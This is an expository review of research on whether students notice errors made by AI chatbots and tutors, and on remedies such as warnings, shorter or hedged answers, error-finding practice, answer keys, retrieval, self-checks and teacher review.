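Leaving the chat can keep a student from acting on an error, but it doesn't reveal the error, and the student may also abandon a correct explanation that was merely confusing. A student who leaves to read the textbook is much better off than one who leaves the homework undone, though the two look the same in a chat log.

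### What students say and what they do

In surveys, nearly all students say they check AI output. Fan and Liu surveyed 313 students in China in July and August 2026, and 91.6% agreed that they verify it. In the seven Virginia Tech assignments, between 93% and 100% of the students who used an LLM reported checking its output in at least one way.

Other kinds of evidence suggest much less checking. In the chat histories, only 7 of the 36 students openly expressed distrust of ChatGPT's answers, with phrases such as "are you sure" or "that doesn't make sense". The researchers in Leicester rarely saw learners check an answer against an outside source. Few users of the error-prone statistics tutor checked its answers, and some skipped checking because they saw no conflict with what they already believed.

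Much of this gap comes from what counts as checking. At Virginia Tech, between 71% and 82% of users said they checked by their own reasoning, and for 18.8% of responses this was the only check. "Reasoning" could mean working through the problem on paper or reading the answer and finding that it made sense, and an observer would see only the first. The survey question also matters, because someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully agree that they verify AI output and still accept most errors.

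When asked how they check LLM output, students may also say what sounds responsible. Those in the Virginia Tech course were taught to assess the output's reliability and then asked, after each assignment, how they had done so. Fan and Liu included their survey question about verification among those on responsible use.

The chat histories, by contrast, understate how many students check answers, because a student who finds a mistake in a textbook and never mentions it to ChatGPT leaves no trace in the log. Seven in 36 students voiced distrust to ChatGPT, but the share who checked its answers must be at least as high and could be much higher. The histories also end in January 2024, and students may have changed their habits since then. The observation in Leicester covered books and conversation as well as the screen, but it involved one medical school and an early version of ChatGPT.

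Learners probably check answers often but unevenly, and people in the general population seem to do the same. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports that chatbot users most often check facts by looking online, reading the sources the chatbot gives, or seeing what other internet users have said. These users thought it important to be able to judge whether an answer was factual, especially on medical and legal questions, but they did not check consistently.

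Learners who are willing to check an answer may still be unable to judge it. In Fan and Liu's survey, 89.1% of students said they had become more efficient with AI, but only 74.4% said they had become better at judging whether its output was accurate. In the Boston survey, large majorities felt able to tell whether an AI solution was correct. Neither survey tested how well respondents could judge accuracy.

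Some students check answers carefully. One of Fan and Liu's interviewees, who had been misled by invented references, now asks for a link to each paper and confirms that it exists. Another found errors in figures and now recalculates them by hand. A Karlstad student rewrote AI-generated code and made sure they understood it before using it. In the chat histories, one student tested statements about set theory one at a time and corrected ChatGPT's notation. Another repeatedly questioned answers before accepting them during 62 turns on geology.

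Many of these students were working on material they partly understood. The student who noticed that ChatGPT's equation left out the density had to know that it belonged there. Ahmad points out that students often turn to AI because they lack this knowledge, so those who most need to check an answer are the least able to. One of Fan and Liu's interviewees, who was unfamiliar with tax law, accepted a wrong answer about it and later concluded that judging such an answer requires knowing the field.

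## What helps learners catch errors

Beginners cannot check an answer well just by thinking harder about it. Remedies are therefore meant either to make wrong answers easier to spot or to keep them from reaching learners. A remedy aimed at learners should raise the detection rate more than the false rejection rate, because one that only makes learners suspicious will raise both. Several experiments measured neither rate, which limits what their results can show.

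### Warnings

Many chatbots display a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which is easy to add. In autumn 2025, Nagashima and colleagues at Saarland University tested a similar message with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a secondary school in Tokyo. The pupils practised simultaneous equations with software in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback. Some pupils saw a pop-up message three times, warning them that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw only a request to read his messages carefully. The researchers had written all of Maddox's hints in advance, without errors, so the software behaved identically for both groups.

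Pupils who saw the warning asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 in the other group (p = 0.02). The groups did not differ significantly in how many errors they made or how long they took. Many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so the researchers did not report how much pupils had learned.

The extra hints are weak evidence of better checking. They came from Maddox, the source that the warning told pupils to doubt. Some pupils may have been checking whether his messages were consistent, but others may have become less sure of themselves or clicked through the hints to get to the answer. Nagashima and colleagues raise similar possibilities. Maddox made no errors, so the experiment could not measure how often pupils catch them. The researchers also compared the groups on three outcomes, and a simple correction for the multiple comparisons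 raises the p-value from 0.02 to 0.06.

In spring 2024, in an experiment reported in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 students in a Canadian university's databases course a GPT-4 tutor that made errors. Students first answered a hard question alone, choosing any number of five options, and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. For some students, chosen at random, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check that the replies were accurate.

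Having their own answer to compare with the tutor's evidently did not protect students on a question the tutor handled badly. They often asked it whether a particular option was correct, and the researchers suspect that it tended to agree. By revising their answers, students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1, while their confidence rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale.

Students who saw the reminder lost 0.05 marks on average, and the others lost 0.14 (p = 0.06). Bo and colleagues conclude that reminders may reduce over-reliance and recommend them as a cheap measure, though they expect the effect to fade. But students can also avoid a tutor's errors by ignoring it completely. Because the tutor's advice on this question was mostly poor, the experiment can't show whether the reminder would have made students ignore good advice too.

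### Why a constant warning cannot single out an error

A warning that appears with every answer gives learners no reason to doubt one answer more than another. At most, they learn from it that the tutor is sometimes wrong.

Suppose that a tutor gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and that a student has time to look up 15. If all 100 carry the same warning and the student picks 15 at random, the student will find 1.5 errors on average. If the tutor instead marks 15 answers as doubtful and 8 of them are wrong, the student finds 8 errors with the same effort. (These numbers are invented.)

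A constant warning can still help if it persuades a student who never checks answers to start, but it can do harm if the student trusts the tutor less and still doesn't check. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, a student who rejects 20 at random will, on average, avoid 2 errors and reject 18 correct answers.

To vary its warnings usefully, a tutor needs a measure of confidence that is related to whether its answers are right. Moon's test suggested that the confidence a model states is a poor measure. The model's internal probabilities are more promising, since people judged the accuracy of answers better when Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to those probabilities. Even a good measure of this kind will miss stable errors, because the model's confidence in those answers is high.

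### Uncertain wording and shorter answers

In April 2026, Li and colleagues published a follow-up to the statistics tutor experiment, in which they tested two changes to how a chatbot words its answers. One change made the chatbot always express uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

A likely reason is that the chatbot expressed the same uncertainty when it was right. Learners who take that uncertainty seriously will use the chatbot less, and so miss its good explanations as well as its errors. So the drop in adopted errors doesn't show that learners could tell which answers were wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the uncertainty signal more credible and keep learners engaged with the material even when they stop using the chatbot.

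The other change was to make the answers shorter. This helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but it did not lead them to use other resources more. If a tutor argues that all squares are rectangles, that this shape is a rectangle, and that it must therefore be a square, a reader can see the fault more easily in three lines than in thirty. But if the tutor gives the wrong formula for a standard deviation, a shorter answer does not make the error easier to see, and the learner has to look the formula up.

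Answers may also be too short. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 working adults to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. The researchers had put errors into seven of the answers by changing the conclusion but not the reasoning. They sorted the answers into three groups by length, from 42 to 150 words. The table gives their statistical model's estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

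| Length of the answer | Wrong answers recognised as wrong | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% (13–42) | 71.5% (53–85) |
| Medium | 54.2% (36–71) | 81.1% (72–88) |
| Long | 30.7% (17–49) | 79.5% (54–93) |

Medium-length answers did best in both columns, so they did not simply make people more suspicious. To catch these planted errors, readers had to notice that the reasoning led to a different conclusion from the one stated. A very short answer may contain too little reasoning to show the mismatch, and a longer one may make it harder to spot.

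The evidence for an ideal length is weak, though. The study spread seven wrong answers over three lengths, just over two per length, so the differences could come from the particular questions. The longest answer was only 150 words, and many chatbot explanations are longer. The result therefore doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, whose shorter answers may have been as long as the medium ones in this study.

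### Practice with errors

Teachers can also have learners practise on a chatbot that is known to make mistakes. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, ran workshops in which 115 learners aged roughly 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. The learners did not know that the software sometimes made these chatbots give wrong answers. A separate model graded each child's instructions, and if it rated them unclear, too loose or inconsistent, the software rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but materially wrong. The children tested their chatbots, looked for errors and revised the instructions. They could also send a reply to another model for a fact check, or compare two models' answers side by side.

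In surveys, the middle and high school students reported significantly more awareness of hallucinations after the workshop than before it. The study had no comparison group, and students who feel more aware of errors may not catch more of them. Students who have just finished a workshop on chatbot errors also know which answer is expected of them.

The design may also have taught children that clear instructions prevent errors, because the planted errors stopped once a child's instructions were good enough. Real chatbots make mistakes even when the instructions are perfectly clear.

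Some of the children's choices suggest what such lessons need to address. The elementary and middle school students set their chatbots to sound more confident than the high school students did. Middle school students deliberately designed 10 of their 34 hobby chatbots to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One of these students called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy", including one built to be wrong, because the chatbots did what they were meant to do. A child who uses the word this way may call a tutor trustworthy without meaning that its answers are true.

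Better evidence comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), which compared students who had and had not attended an AI-literacy workshop. In a science task, the trained students were about 15 percentage points less likely to accept a prompt the researchers suggested, and they judged more accurately whether AI answers were correct. Accuracy is a more useful measure here than the detection rate alone, because rejecting every answer catches every error but improves accuracy only when most answers are wrong.

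Both groups were better at judging answers to specific prompts than to vague ones, and the gap was larger for the trained students. The workshop therefore seems to have helped less with answers to vague prompts. When trained students used a vague prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, more often than the comparison group did.

Another approach is to teach people which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. According to *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), this made people better at anticipating failures in 10 subjects but worse in 4. A rule such as "it is bad at geometry" makes people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones, and may make them too trusting in other subjects. Such rules also go out of date whenever the model changes.

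Teachers can demonstrate the limits of AI in ordinary lessons. In spring 2026, one section of the Boston University mechanics course had nine demonstrations of 10 to 15 minutes each, about two hours in total. In one, the instructor uploaded course problems and assessed the answers in front of the class. Others covered group projects, research on learning, and how to turn a general chatbot into a Socratic tutor.

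Geng and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Of the 60 students who attended at least one demonstration and answered the survey, 25 said attending had changed how they used AI at least somewhat, and 21 said it had made no change at all. Only 9 called themselves very or extremely engaged. The most common complaint was that the demonstrations were not useful enough for the course.

The study did not test whether students caught more errors. Students were not randomly assigned to the section with demonstrations, and one of the researchers taught it. The survey recorded changes in checking over the semester for all sections together, so those changes can't be credited to the demonstrations.

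*Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) presents AlgoGPT, a tutor that programming students could use to practise finding errors more regularly. In one mode, the student describes what a program should do and AlgoGPT writes code with subtle mistakes for the student to find. But the student knows the mistakes are there, and someone who becomes good at finding them may still check less carefully when using an ordinary chatbot that is right nineteen times out of twenty.

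### Answer keys and course texts

Changes to the tutor can protect learners who would never notice an error. One of the simplest is to put an answer key in the tutor's prompt.

In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) measured how much this helps. They trained small open models on math tutoring conversations. Some models received only the conversation, while others also received the correct solution, a note on whether the student's work was right, or both. GPT-5 then judged whether each of 1,000 replies was free of factual errors, such as wrong numbers or invented details about the student's work. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B after its first stage of training.

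| What the tutor received besides the conversation | All error-free replies | Error-free when the student was wrong | Error-free when the student was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% | 21.5% | 69.1% |
| The solution | 49.7% | 26.5% | 71.0% |
| Whether the student's work was right | 55.6% | 35.9% | 73.7% |
| Both | 59.7% | 39.7% | 78.1% |

The solution alone added 3.4 percentage points, while the note about the student's work added 9.3. A tutor with the solution still has to compare it with what the student wrote, and the small model seems to have often made mistakes in that comparison, much as GPT-4 did in Munich.

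A smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern after the first stage of training. But after a second stage, which taught the models to prefer better replies to worse ones, the note alone made Qwen3-8B less accurate (39.2% error-free, down from 48.4%). So the benefit depends on how developers train the model.

Even with both kinds of help, the model often copied a wrong number from the problem or the student's work. Extra training on examples with altered numbers raised its share of error-free replies from 60.1% to 70.1%. GPT-5 scored 96.2% on the same test, though it was marking its own replies. A school may therefore gain more from choosing a stronger model than from adding answer keys to a weak one.

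Petukhova and colleagues suggest using separate components to solve the problem, check the student's answer and write the feedback. The tutor in the fence study worked this way, with ordinary code marking the equations. But somebody has to supply the solutions or build software that produces them, and an error in a solution can carry over into the feedback. Students also ask questions that nobody has prepared a solution for.

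For such questions, a tutor can instead use retrieval, in which software searches the textbook or lecture notes for passages related to the student's question and adds them to the prompt. This can give the tutor the course's own definitions and methods, and give the student a page to check. Retrieval fails if the search finds the wrong passage or the model misreads the right one. Handa and Azad found that the search also tends to work less well when students spread a question over several messages.

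Giving a chatbot course files doesn't guarantee accurate answers. In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 900 conversations between learners or other intended users and 35 chatbots that college teachers had set up. Although 32 of the chatbots had at least one reference file, such as a syllabus, a rubric or a textbook, 10.1% of the conversations contained incorrect content. The files may have prevented many other errors, but the researchers did not test this by running the same chatbots without them.

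### Checking replies before students see them

A tutor can also check its draft before sending it. Ordinary code can test a calculation, as Khanmigo's math agent does, and a second model can look for false claims. The cheapest method is to instruct the tutor's own model to check its reasoning, but a model that is consistently wrong about something will probably miss the error when it checks.

Liu and colleagues added six instructions, including one of this kind, to ten of the teachers' chatbots. Others were to explain the chatbot's role, ask one question at a time and keep messages manageable. They then recruited 200 American college students online and randomly assigned each to an original or a modified chatbot. The students played the intended user for a median of eight minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol marked the conversations, after its labels had closely matched human labels on a sample of 45.

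Incorrect content appeared in 10.3% of conversations with the original chatbots and 2.1% with the modified ones. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 2.6 to 14.1 percentage points, so the instructions very probably helped, but by an uncertain amount. The modified chatbots gave away the answer too early more often, in 9.8% of conversations compared with 6.0% for the originals. Liu and colleagues think the instructions to ask fewer questions led the chatbots to answer sooner.

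The self-check may not account for all of the improvement. The same set of instructions also reduced the share of conversations that gave the student too much information, from 39.7% to 7.6%. A chatbot that writes less makes fewer claims, so it has fewer chances to be wrong. Separating these effects would require testing each instruction alone. The students were also role-playing, and the study did not measure what they learned.

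Human reviewers can catch errors that an automated check would miss. In the LearnLM trial, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, teachers read every draft reply, and their median edit changed only 59 characters. But this required a teacher for every conversation, which removes much of the reason for using a chatbot.

Expert reviewers also miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

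Suppose teachers reviewed 1,000 tutor replies at these rates, and 50 of the replies were wrong. They would stop 22 of the wrong replies and 95 of the right ones. The other 28 wrong replies would reach students with a teacher's approval. Teachers would probably do better at checking algebra, which is a very different task from rating videos, but the example shows why human review doesn't guarantee that errors are caught.

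Testing a tutor before students use it takes less time than reading every message. A lecturer who had tried a few typical answers to each exercise in the Munich exam might have noticed the two exercises that Herklotz and colleagues found most troublesome. Fixing or removing those exercises would have eliminated about 38% of the faulty feedback.

### Who should be responsible for catching errors

People disagree about whether learners, teachers or developers should be mainly responsible for catching errors. In the Toronto experiment, Bo and colleagues found that many students did not want this responsibility. These students asked for reliable answers, or at least for citations and links to course material that would make checking easier. One student wanted a guarantee that any mistakes in assignments or exams would count against the tutor and not the student.

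There is a good case for making developers responsible for catching errors. A correction to the tutor reaches every learner, including those who never check its answers. Developers can also measure error rates before release, while a student sees only one answer at a time. Most errors in the statistics tutor went unreported, and it seems unfair to blame beginners for missing errors in material they are still learning. In *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, Li (2025) urges caution about deploying such material and offers guidelines for assessing its impact first.

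However, developers of a general chatbot can't anticipate every course. They don't know, for example, that a lecturer has supplied an intermediate value or that a class uses a particular definition. No developer has removed all errors, and a tutor that is nearly always right may leave its users less prepared for the errors it still makes.

Teachers know things about the course that developers don't. They can supply solutions, try the exercises and predict common misunderstandings. Their approval also affects how much students trust a tutor. Some of the Toronto students said they would rely on their tutor because their instructor had approved it, and one would not have trusted it without the professor's guarantee. A teacher who recommends a tutor therefore has some duty to test it first. Many teachers in *EduWild* did so, since 60% of the teachers' own conversations with the released chatbots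 took place before the first outside user arrived.

Teachers have limited time and can't supervise a chatbot that a student uses at home. One in ten of the *EduWild* conversations contained incorrect content even though teachers had written the instructions. If teachers were responsible for every answer, many would probably ban chatbots, and students would then use them without guidance.

The Boston mechanics course allows students to use AI outside class but makes them "responsible for the accuracy and validity" of the work they produce. Only students see every answer they get and know what they meant to write. They will also use unreliable sources after they leave school, and someone who has always relied on a teacher or a company to check may never learn to do it. The argument for making students responsible is strongest when they already know the basics and are handing in work as their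 own.

A school could reasonably require a ten-year-old, or anyone meeting a topic for the first time, to make the checks they can make, such as confirming that a source exists, running a program or redoing a calculation. It can't reasonably expect them to recognise a plausible but false explanation of a concept they haven't yet learned. For such errors, beginners depend on the people who build the tutor and the teachers who choose it.
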